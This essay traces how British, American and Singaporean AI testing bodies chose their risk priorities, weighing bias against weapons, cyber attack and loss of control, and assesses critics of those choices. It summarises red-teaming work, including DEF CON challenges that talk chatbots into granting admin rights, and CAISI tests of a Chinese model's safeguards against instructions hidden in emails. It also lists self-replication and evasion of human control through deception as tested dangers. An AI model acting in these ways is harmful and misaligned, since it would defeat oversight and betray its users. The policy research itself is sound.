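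The specialities of AISI's first safety partners can only partly explain its choice of subjects. By 2025 AISI had added emotional dependence on chatbots, the labour market and child sexual abuse, none of which those partners had specialised in. Its staff and ministers could evidently add subjects of their own, but they did not add bias.

The evidence most directly suggests that ministers were responsible for the February 2025 decision. Kyle belonged to a different party from the ministers who had set up the taskforce, and he had no obvious reason to protect their choice of partners. He could have kept bias in scope, and AISI had staff able to test for it. But he also presented his decision as describing what the team already did. If he meant that, the habits AISI had formed since 2023 made the decision easier, though they did not require it.

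His choice of partners for the renamed institute also suggests that it was meant to serve defence and security bodies. The partners he named included the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, but not the equality regulator.

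## What the United States and Singapore tested with other outside experts

If outside experts determined what Britain tested, governments that worked with different experts should have tested different things. The United States and Singapore both took up testing language models in 2023, mostly without the organisations that worked for the British taskforce. Bias was more prominent in some of their tests than in Britain's. But when the American government listed the AI abilities it considered dangerous, its list was close to Britain's.

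### The public contest at DEF CON

In August 2023 the White House backed a public contest to find flaws in chatbots at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House science office, described the contest as the first public red-teaming event of its kind. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised it. Rumman Chowdhury had co-founded Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, before the British taskforce recruited her.

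According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reports that Humane Intelligence counted more than 17,000 conversations in two and a half days. With more than 165,000 messages in total, the average conversation had about ten.

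The organisers set challenges on 21 topics and later grouped them under factuality, bias, cyber security and "misdirection". They matched challenges to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House had published the year before. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* includes two examples. In one, the model played a company's systems administrator, and the participant had to talk it into granting administrator rights. In the other, the participant had to get the model to claim a qualification that could be harmful, such as being a licensed therapist.

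The chatbots were fairly hard to push into breaking their own rules but easily made false statements, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. OODA Loop reports that Humane Intelligence also found that ordinary conversation could unintentionally lead to biased answers. Avijit Ghosh, a lecturer in AI ethics who volunteered at the event, said it showed that some companies were further along than others in making their models behave responsibly and consistently, according to The Irish Times' *When hackers descended to test AI* (2023).

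A contest like this can show that a flaw exists, but it is a poor measure of how common the flaw is. The participants were trying to make the chatbots fail, and the winners received a graphics processor. ITPro Today noted that the organisers did not claim to have established how widespread the problems were. Bias is especially hard to measure this way, because a single prejudiced answer does not show that a model treats two groups differently. Testers have to ask the same question about both groups, as AISI did in its career-advice test.

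Such events have purposes besides measurement. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes public participation as a way to make people aware of how these systems fail and to put communities' concerns at the centre.

An open contest also suits subjects like bias and misinformation better than biological weapons, because it would be reckless to invite 2,000 strangers to extract weapons advice from a chatbot and then publish what worked. Similarly, a short contract with a security firm favours tests for cyber attack.

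The contest started as an industry collaboration, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Red Teaming Large Language Models at DEF CON 31*, so the White House probably did not choose these experts from scratch. Officials may have backed the contest because it fitted principles they already held, in which case their existing policy led them to the experts.

### Five risks in July, four in October

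The month before the contest, several leading AI companies made voluntary promises to the government, which the White House published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to have insiders and independent experts red-team any new model more powerful than those already released, with "significant attention" to five kinds of risk, including bias and discrimination.

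On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that made some reporting compulsory. Its text is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Until NIST, the federal standards agency, had written guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects:

| Risk | What companies promised to test in July | What they had to report from October |
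|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Biological weapons |
| Cyber attack | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in software | The same |
| Use of tools | Interaction with other systems, including control of physical ones | Use of tools to influence real or virtual events |
| Self-replication | A model's ability to copy itself | The same, and its ability to spread |
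| Social harm | Risks such as bias and discrimination | Nothing specified |

The two lists are so similar that officials probably started from the July version. Bias is the only one of the five risks they left out.

The omission may have had a legal reason. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over industry for national defence, and it is much easier to argue that a biological weapon threatens national defence than that a biased answer does. The omission might also have been temporary, because companies would have to report the results of tests based on NIST's guidance once it was written, and the order's definition of red-teaming covered "harmful or discriminatory outputs".

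The duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". Biden's officials defined these as general models with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. They gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
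- enabling powerful cyber attacks by finding and exploiting weaknesses automatically;
- evading human control through deception.

The officials made danger part of their definition, as Anderljung and colleagues did when they defined frontier AI. A model whose only fault was giving poorer teenagers worse career advice would not have met the definition.

Since nobody can tell in advance what a model will be able to do, the order used computing power as a temporary test. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Owners also had to declare any computing cluster with a theoretical top speed of at least 10²⁰ calculations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the reporting threshold was 10²³ calculations, a thousand times lower. Officials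 were evidently worried about biology in particular, because this threshold covered models far smaller than the most powerful of their time.

Biden also told the Energy Department to develop tools to test whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to critical infrastructure and energy security. The department was to use existing tools and consult AI companies, academics, civil society and outside evaluators. NIST was to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, and the order gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples.

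So the American government planned to test for much the same dangers as Britain, although it had no taskforce made up of Britain's partner organisations. This weakens the claim that a government would have chosen to test for biological and cyber attack risks only if those organisations were involved.

Self-replication's place on the White House list is harder to explain without the influence of the AI safety community. Police forces and security agencies have long worried about hackers and weapons, but few would have thought of a chatbot that copies itself. ARC Evals had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for this ability before the White House listed it, and both companies had signed the July commitments. The idea may well have reached officials through them.

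### Discrimination as a problem for employers and landlords

The October order's many provisions on discrimination mostly concerned the people and organisations that use AI. Biden's statement of principles, published in the Federal Register, refers to AI deepening discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare. He told the Labor Department to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI to hire, and the housing department to issue guidance on the software landlords use to screen tenants.

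Under this approach, officials can hold a landlord responsible for rejecting someone because of a biased score, whichever model produced it. Nobody has to test the model for bias before its release.

This division gives some support to the idea that governments tested for risks that no other part of the state could handle. American agencies had decades of experience enforcing civil rights law but very little experience checking whether a chatbot could help make a pathogen. But Biden's officials seem to have recognised that enforcing the law was not the same as testing models, because their civil rights principle also called for "robust technical evaluations". They did not attach a reporting duty to that principle, although they created one for weapons and cyber attack.

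### The funded fellows in Washington

Bordelon (2023) offered another explanation of Washington's priorities in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which Politico published two weeks before Biden signed the order. He reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder with close links to effective altruism, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Bordelon described the fellows as part of a wider network that was urging policymakers to put the risk of an AI apocalypse at the top of their agenda, potentially "boxing out other worries".

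A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) found that several well-funded AI policy groups had recently appeared in Washington, most of them linked to effective altruism. Some wanted limits on the development of advanced models.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in government, described its work in less ideological terms. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* (2023), the institute wanted to create a supply of public servants who understood technology, and it trained people for placements of one or two years. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on policies in which their funder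 had an interest.

Both positions can be right, since Congress was short of technical knowledge and the people who supplied it may have brought their own view of what mattered. But the source of a fellow's salary does not show what the fellow advised, and the White House, not Congress, made most of the decisions about testing in 2023.

The evidence is better for RAND, which was also one of the British taskforce's partners. Its head, Jason Matheny, had once sat on Horizon's advisory board. The Washington Examiner reported that he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a "key executive action" that the White House was expected to take the following week. If he meant Biden's AI order, as the timing suggests, then one of Britain's outside evaluators had also advised the American government.

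Matheny did not say which parts of the action RAND had informed. The White House had already listed biological weapons, cyber attack and self-replication in July, so in October RAND is more likely to have influenced details such as the thresholds, or the decision to make reporting compulsory. RAND may also have given advice before July, but Matheny's remark is not evidence of that.

The fellows explain the order's treatment of bias even less well. If their network wanted to remove present harms from federal policy, it failed, because the administration included instructions on hiring and housing in the same order.

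### Singapore's catalogue of existing tests

Singapore began with tests for fairness. Its media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, had developed AI Verify, a voluntary set of checks for companies that use AI. NUS Law's *Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes* describes its process checks, in which a company records how it has managed a problem, and its technical tests, in which software examines the AI system itself. AI Verify had process checks for eight principles but technical tests for only three: fairness, explainability (whether people can understand why a system reached its result) and robustness.

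The regulator designed these tools for older kinds of AI, such as a program that scores loan applications. In June 2023 it set up the AI Verify Foundation to draw on contributions from outside government. Four months later the regulator and the foundation published *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023), a draft catalogue of evaluations for language models.

The catalogue collected tests that others had already developed, sorted them by subject and method, and recommended a baseline set. Its classification also included extreme risks. But the recommended tests were meant to help companies prevent risks such as misinformation and bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launch first-of-its-kind Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox*.

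Far more published tests covered bias than extreme risks, and Singapore's recommendations roughly followed what was available. This is the clearest sign in any of the three countries that the supply of tests can influence which risks a government chooses. It also shows that the British taskforce could have run many of the same published tests in 2023 at little cost.

Singapore later worked with the non-profit Humane Intelligence on cultural bias, which a test written for American users may miss. A model could avoid every American racial stereotype and still repeat prejudices about, say, Malay or Tamil speakers. That work came after the 2023 catalogue, so Humane Intelligence can't have been the reason Singapore included bias in it. More likely, the regulator was already interested in bias and chose Humane Intelligence for that reason.

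### Why three countries are not enough

In all three cases, the government may simply have picked experts who suited its aims. Singapore had technical tests for fairness before it compiled the catalogue, and the White House had published its AI Bill of Rights before DEF CON. In Britain, Sunak was talking about extreme risks before the taskforce announced any partners.

The three governments were also doing different jobs. Britain wanted to test the most powerful models itself and needed the companies' consent. Singapore was advising companies that put other developers' models into their products. A bank using a chatbot routinely has to deal with bias and invented facts, but not biological weapons. The American order used defence law to demand information from developers. These governments might have chosen different tests even with the same advisers.

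Hiring an expert is not enough to give them influence, as Chowdhury's brief appointment in Britain showed. Their influence also depends on how long they stay and what the people in charge want.

### The American centre after 2025

A change of government within one country avoids some of these problems, because the legal system and the companies stay much the same. In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

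Three days later Trump signed a replacement, in which he said that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias" (Federal Register, 2025). In July 2025, in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, he ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of political neutrality. In December he criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force models to produce false results (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025).

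In federal policy, "bias" had come to mean political slant. To test for slant, an evaluator might ask a model about a disputed policy and judge whether the answer favours one side. Unlike AISI's comparison of career advice for two teenagers, this requires a view of what a neutral answer would be. A model could pass the political test and still recommend worse careers to poorer teenagers. Some efforts to correct discrimination might count as slant under the new policy.

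Under Biden, the government's testing centre was the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it industry's main government contact for testing, according to SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy. In 2026 its name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to include Trump's preferred term for AI, super intelligence.

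NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's current work. The center evaluates "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American models with those of rival countries and looks for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in the rival models. The page does not mention discrimination or the evasion of human control, which is one of the three dangers in Biden's definition, though the risks it lists are only examples.

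CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows these priorities in practice. The testers measured the open-weight Chinese model's general abilities and its skill at cyber attack. They also tested its safeguards and whether an attacker could hijack it by hiding instructions in emails or documents. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building attacks on real software. It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. The testers reported no results on discrimination.

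In July 2026 the American and British institutes jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, for cyber abilities alone. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average in the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

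NIST has also announced that CAISSI will take comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift. CAISSI's predecessor signed a research agreement with OpenMined, which partnered with the British taskforce in 2023.

After the change of president, Trump's officials kept biology and cyber attack as priorities, though they had no obvious loyalty to the AI safety community or to Biden's advisers. Governments evidently have their own reasons to care about these risks. Loss of control, where the community's influence was strongest, is less prominent than it was in 2023.

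The centre still has little capacity of its own. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had lost two directors since April and had stopped publishing reports on how safely models performed. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this might let politics or industry affect the centre's findings.

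Like AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation depends on companies' cooperation. In 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), also relies on voluntary access. It lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

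Security agencies use a secret test of cyber ability to decide which models those are. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposed bringing in outside evaluators again, and suggested research centres that already work for the defence and security agencies, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

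## The criticism that the choice of risks was imported

Some critics in 2023 thought that the British government had borrowed its priorities along with its testers. In their view, a small community had decided years earlier that catastrophe was the most important risk from AI, and the government adopted that judgement when it hired the community's members. Critics rarely set out the whole argument in one place, but it rests on four claims:

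1. The evaluators already agreed on which risks mattered most.
2. Officials knew too little to judge that ranking for themselves.
3. Once the government had tests for certain risks, people began to treat those risks as the whole of AI safety.
4. The people whom AI systems were already harming had little say.

### How the safety community formed its views

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton, examines how the AI safety community sustains itself and spreads its ideas. Ahmed said in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that they began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had set up before his exchange went bankrupt. The researchers then analysed the community's main activities, including web forums, career advice and prize competitions.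 In a companion study, they asked alignment researchers what they did at work every day and how they knew they were making progress.

They concluded that these activities reinforce one another. Newcomers read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Much of the research appears on forums without peer review, and people who consider the problem urgent quickly build on it. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) write in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, a report on a meeting at Stanford, that moderators on one forum decide who is expert enough to contribute. Forecasts help with recruitment, especially when AI improves faster than expected. Valenzuela and Harding name Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety among the non-profits that effective altruists fund. Both were partners of the British taskforce.

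This is good evidence that people who join the community learn to put extreme risks first. It is weaker evidence about the taskforce, because Ahmed and her colleagues did not study it and only four of the 11 partners came from the community. The researchers also left AI ethics out of their analysis, so they could not show that the safety community was unusually closed. It may be only slightly more closed than the ethics community. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were within their own field, compared with 68.2% for ethics researchers.

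Members of the community also disagreed with one another. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but more of them disputed the standard views than McLean had expected. *From paperclips to bombs*, an analysis of the community's writing, found that the focus moved towards more tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT, and that most authors wrote about the full range of risks. Neither finding rules out a shared priority, because people can disagree about whether a pandemic or an AI takeover is more likely and still agree that both matter more than bias.

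Experts as a group do not agree on how to rank AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each picked the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyber attacks (26.8% of experts), followed by centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top risk got only about twice the share expected by chance. The survey covers a later period, but it suggests that concern about weapons and cyber attacks is not limited to one community.

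### What officials could judge for themselves

The department that housed the taskforce had one frontier AI researcher when Ian Hogarth became chair. Shazeda Ahmed argues that people outside the field can mistake a well-connected minority for the consensus. Her example in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* is TIME magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI, where about a fifth of the names in recent years came from AI safety. Officials had better sources than a magazine, but with one specialist they would have struggled to tell whether a view was widely held or came from a well-organised minority.

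The warnings could also reach political leaders without any help from evaluators. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament, according to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*

The British government could also consult national security officials about biological weapons and cyber attack, and three of them sat on the taskforce's seven-member advisory board. They could judge whether a hostile state would want an AI system that could carry out cyber attacks, even if they couldn't tell how close chatbots were to doing so. No agency had comparable experience of AI systems escaping human control, so officials had to rely much more on the specialists who had raised that risk.

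Officials heard from critics of the safety community, some of whom reviewed the October discussion paper. But ministers had already chosen the summit's focus by then, so even an official who understood the dispute might have been unable to change which risks the testers worked on.

In February 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a different kind of dependence, a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee, as reported in SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The warning was about the AI industry, and it applies to safety non-profits only where their interests coincide with the companies'.

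The committee also thought the government had "recently pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety", according to Lewis Silkin's *UK regulation of AI and large language models* (2024). This resembles the ethics researchers' complaint, but the committee wanted more attention to business opportunities as well as to near-term risks. Its examples of near-term security risks included cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. AISI was already working on cyber attacks, so its programme partly covered these risks.

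### How a test can narrow the meaning of safety

In July 2023, a month after Hogarth's appointment, *Science* published *AI safety on whose terms?*, a letter by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the social scientist Alondra Nelson. They cited the £100 million taskforce as a sign that governments were turning to the field of AI safety for answers. They warned that research priorities were already being set and that the field's "prevailing technical agenda" could not answer critical questions. In their view, only a sociotechnical approach could limit either the current or the potential dangers of advanced AI.

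A sociotechnical evaluation covers a model's users and setting as well as its outputs. Lazar explained the reasoning at the Stanford workshop, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. He argued that researchers who want to set a goal such as "safety" need to understand how technology interacts with incentives and power as well as how it works. For example, testers learn little about the danger of an attack from a chatbot's answers to microbiology questions unless they also consider who has a laboratory and who would notice an unusual order of materials.

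This criticism applies to the method as much as to the choice of risks. The taskforce could have tested for bias just as narrowly, by counting stereotypes in a model's answers. Conversely, a study of how much a model helps a novice in a real laboratory meets part of Lazar and Nelson's demand, because it tests a person and a model together.

The meaning of "safety" was also in dispute. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that counts any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. They argue that safety researchers and organisations often think and talk about their field in ways that conflict with this definition. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) notes that a model could meet a standard written to prevent mass casualties and still discriminate, and that a model that treats people fairly could help cause a disaster.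 Wang also recalls that Kamala Harris, then US Vice President, challenged the summit's focus during her visit to Britain. Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) described a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers had documented and the risks governments discussed at events such as the Bletchley summit. Most of the team worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. They reviewed 167 papers, many of which dealt with bias and discrimination, and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories, ranging from effects on individuals to effects on the environment.

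The review shows that the government had plenty of published research on present harms to draw on. It is less useful for measuring how far government discussions differed from that research, because Domínguez Hernández and colleagues started from papers they had chosen on algorithmic harms and did not systematically compare the two. They also warned that many of the papers had not been peer reviewed.

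Bias was formally in scope in 2023, and AISI ran a test for it, which is the obvious reply to the critics. But bias later disappeared, first from AISI's results and then from its remit. This supports the critics better than anything the taskforce published in its first few months, though it doesn't show that testing caused the change. Ministers may have had their own reasons to prefer security.

Another reply, which *Mind the Gap* calls the "scoping argument", is that engineers find many of the ethics community's recommendations hard to turn into anything they can build or measure. This difficulty may explain why a taskforce with a few months to prepare for a summit avoided some subjects, but AISI's career-advice test shows that it could measure at least one kind of unfairness.

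Outsiders also find it hard to see what the government has not tested. If a company refuses to let AISI examine a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

### The letter from civil society

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Rishi Sunak in a letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity". The campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* lists Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories.

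Critics of the summit objected to a "closed door event" that concentrated on remote risks from systems built by the companies trying to shape the rules. Their own examples of risks were algorithms that fire workers, lenders that profile people by postcode, and police forces that rely on discredited predictions of crime. They asked for affected communities to have an equal say at the summit and in the work that followed.

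Kate Bell of the TUC said that AI was already affecting who gets hired and fired, but that working people had no part in the discussions. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said that British public bodies were using automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". Her point was especially awkward for the government because it could have examined its own systems without asking any AI company for access.

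The letter is strong evidence that organisations representing affected people felt excluded. It is less direct evidence about testing, because the signatories were writing about the summit and did not propose particular evaluations. They also acknowledged that civil society had some involvement, which they described as "selective and limited". The taskforce had taken on two secondees from the Collective Intelligence Project, but both specialised in public participation and did not represent workers or benefit claimants.

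One argument for including more people comes from technical AI safety itself. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a machine that pursues a goal covering only some of the things its user cares about. Under fairly mild assumptions, the machine eventually sacrifices what the goal leaves out to get more of what the goal includes, and the result can become arbitrarily bad by the user's own standards. At the Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Menell suggested a second reading in which each of those things matters to a different person. Anyone whose interests the goal omits then ends up worse off, rather than just missing out on the benefits.

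Something similar could happen with testing. Suppose a company has ten safety engineers, five of whom work on bias, and the government publishes scores only for biology and cyber attack. The company might move all ten engineers to those two subjects to improve its scores. But the mathematical result assumes that the interests are independent, and participants at the workshop doubted that this is always true of real systems. If work on safeguards also made a model less prejudiced, people worried about bias could gain from it too.

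Consulting the public was practical by 2023. The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic had asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a language model. Valenzuela and Harding report that a model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's own and showed slightly less bias. However, the organisers kept only rules that enough participants agreed on, which may favour the majority's views. Small groups are often the most at risk from bias.

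### Heidy Khlaaf's different objection

Heidy Khlaaf, who had led Trail of Bits' cyber work for the taskforce, later questioned what such tests can establish. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that AI developers and safety organisations have replaced established safety engineering with broad tests of what models can do. It mentions Britain's AI Security Institute as one of the government bodies taking this approach. Khlaaf and West both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research institute that studies the AI industry's power.

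Safety engineers begin with a use. Put simply, their method has five steps:

1. They specify what the system will do and where.
2. Elected representatives and regulators, with expert advice, decide how much risk from that use is tolerable.
3. Engineers work out how the system could fail and whom it could harm.
4. They turn the tolerable risk into a numerical target.
5. They gather evidence that the system meets the target and present it as a structured argument, called a safety case.

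Suppose pressure in a chemical plant becomes dangerous once every ten years, and regulators will accept one explosion in 20,000 years. The automatic shut-off can then fail at most once in 2,000 times it is needed. That rate falls within the third of four standard "safety integrity levels", which covers failure rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. If engineers relied on testing alone, they would need about 6,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting the target.

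In AISI's cyber puzzles, each model had three attempts, and one success was enough. This is a sensible way to find out what an attacker might get from a model, since an attacker can keep trying. It would be a bad way to approve a shut-off valve, which has to work every time. Khlaaf and West make a similar comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against specific requirements rather than using a single test for all vehicles.

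They also object to technologists deciding how much danger the public should accept. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. But he thought that in a democracy experts should only estimate the risk, and society should decide what was tolerable.

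Adding a bias benchmark to AISI's tests would not answer this complaint. The career-advice test, for example, was not tied to a product in a particular setting, and nobody had decided how large a gap between the advice given to rich and poor teenagers was acceptable. Khlaaf and West's method would require someone to choose a use, such as screening applicants for nursing jobs, and set a limit on unequal treatment before testing. Engineers could also apply the method to a power station's control system without considering bias.

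Khlaaf and West's criticism applies better to military and industrial uses than to the misuse tests of 2023. AISI was testing whether a publicly available model would help attackers, whose uses are hard to specify in advance because they choose their own and do not follow the developer's instructions. Khlaaf and West regard such misuse as a familiar problem, comparable to nuclear proliferation or cyber crime, and separate from the safety of a system in operation. Tests for both may be necessary. But Khlaaf and West's point about thresholds also applies to misuse, because a minister can't judge from a score for biological knowledge whether to worry unless someone has decided how much extra help to an attacker is too much.

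Khlaaf also raised her concern about military use in AI Now's statement on the institute's renaming in February 2025. Khlaaf (2025) focused on the institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which she took as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence. She cited cyber weaknesses in the models and the danger that adversaries could extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate these risks, but warned that superficial tests might lead to systems being approved before they were ready. She called for independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry. The statement does not mention bias, the main concern of other critics of the renaming.

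### Experiments on whether fear of extinction distracts people

Many critics argued more broadly that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms. The editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions on a single topic, which was existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how serious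 their impact would be.

The headlines about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing those harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them.

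In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it, but that experiment recruited only Americans. The second was the only one with British participants, who made up half its sample, so the experiments are slightly less reassuring about Britain than about the United States.

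They also measured the effect of reading a few headlines once. Months of coverage, or hearing the warning from a prime minister, might have a different effect.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also found that messages about AI raised more concern when they described nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. If so, ministers who wanted to follow public opinion in 2023 would have had good reason to test for more of the harms people already worried about.

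But a survey participant can rate both bias and extinction as high concerns, whereas a taskforce with limited staff has to choose which tests to run. A few officials and specialists make that choice, and their views may differ greatly from the public's. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction, noting that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

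To show that talk of extinction distracted the government, critics would need evidence about its decisions on which risks to test. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into three questions: whether the supposed effect occurred, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it came at the expense of work on present harms.

The taskforce's turn to extreme risks probably took no money from bias tests, because the money it used had been planned for infrastructure and public services. It is more likely to have taken staff time, since AISI could have repeated its career-advice test in 2024 but published no new results from it. No public record shows whether anyone proposed repeating the test and was turned down.

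## The argument that catastrophic risks were the real gap in capacity

The UK government had an answer to the charge that it had taken its priorities from outsiders. In November 2023 it wrote that AISI would focus on research that others could not or did not do, and would avoid duplicating the work of existing bodies. On this view, the outside evaluators filled a gap in state capacity.

The argument depends on four claims: weapons-related tests need knowledge that only governments have; in 2023 the companies were mostly testing their own models for such dangers; bias already had laws, regulators and academic tests; and a small new team does the most good where nobody else is working. All four are partly true, but the claim about bias is much weaker than ministers suggested.

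### What only a government could test

To judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous, a tester has to know which steps real attackers find difficult. Governments keep much of that knowledge secret. A tester without it might worry about a harmless answer and miss a dangerous detail. A government also has good reason not to give an outside firm its most sensitive questions.

But the early tests made little use of this advantage. RAND studied attack planning without classified information, a commercial security firm built the first cyber tests, and AISI's own testers asked about a harmless virus as a substitute to avoid revealing secrets. Secret knowledge could still help them choose the right substitute and interpret the answers. That is a good reason for officials to take part in such tests, but it doesn't show that only officials could run them.

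Secrecy does not explain why the government tested for loss of control, since ARC Evals and Apollo had built such tests without government secrets. If secrecy had been the main reason for state testing, the taskforce could have left autonomy testing to the non-profits.

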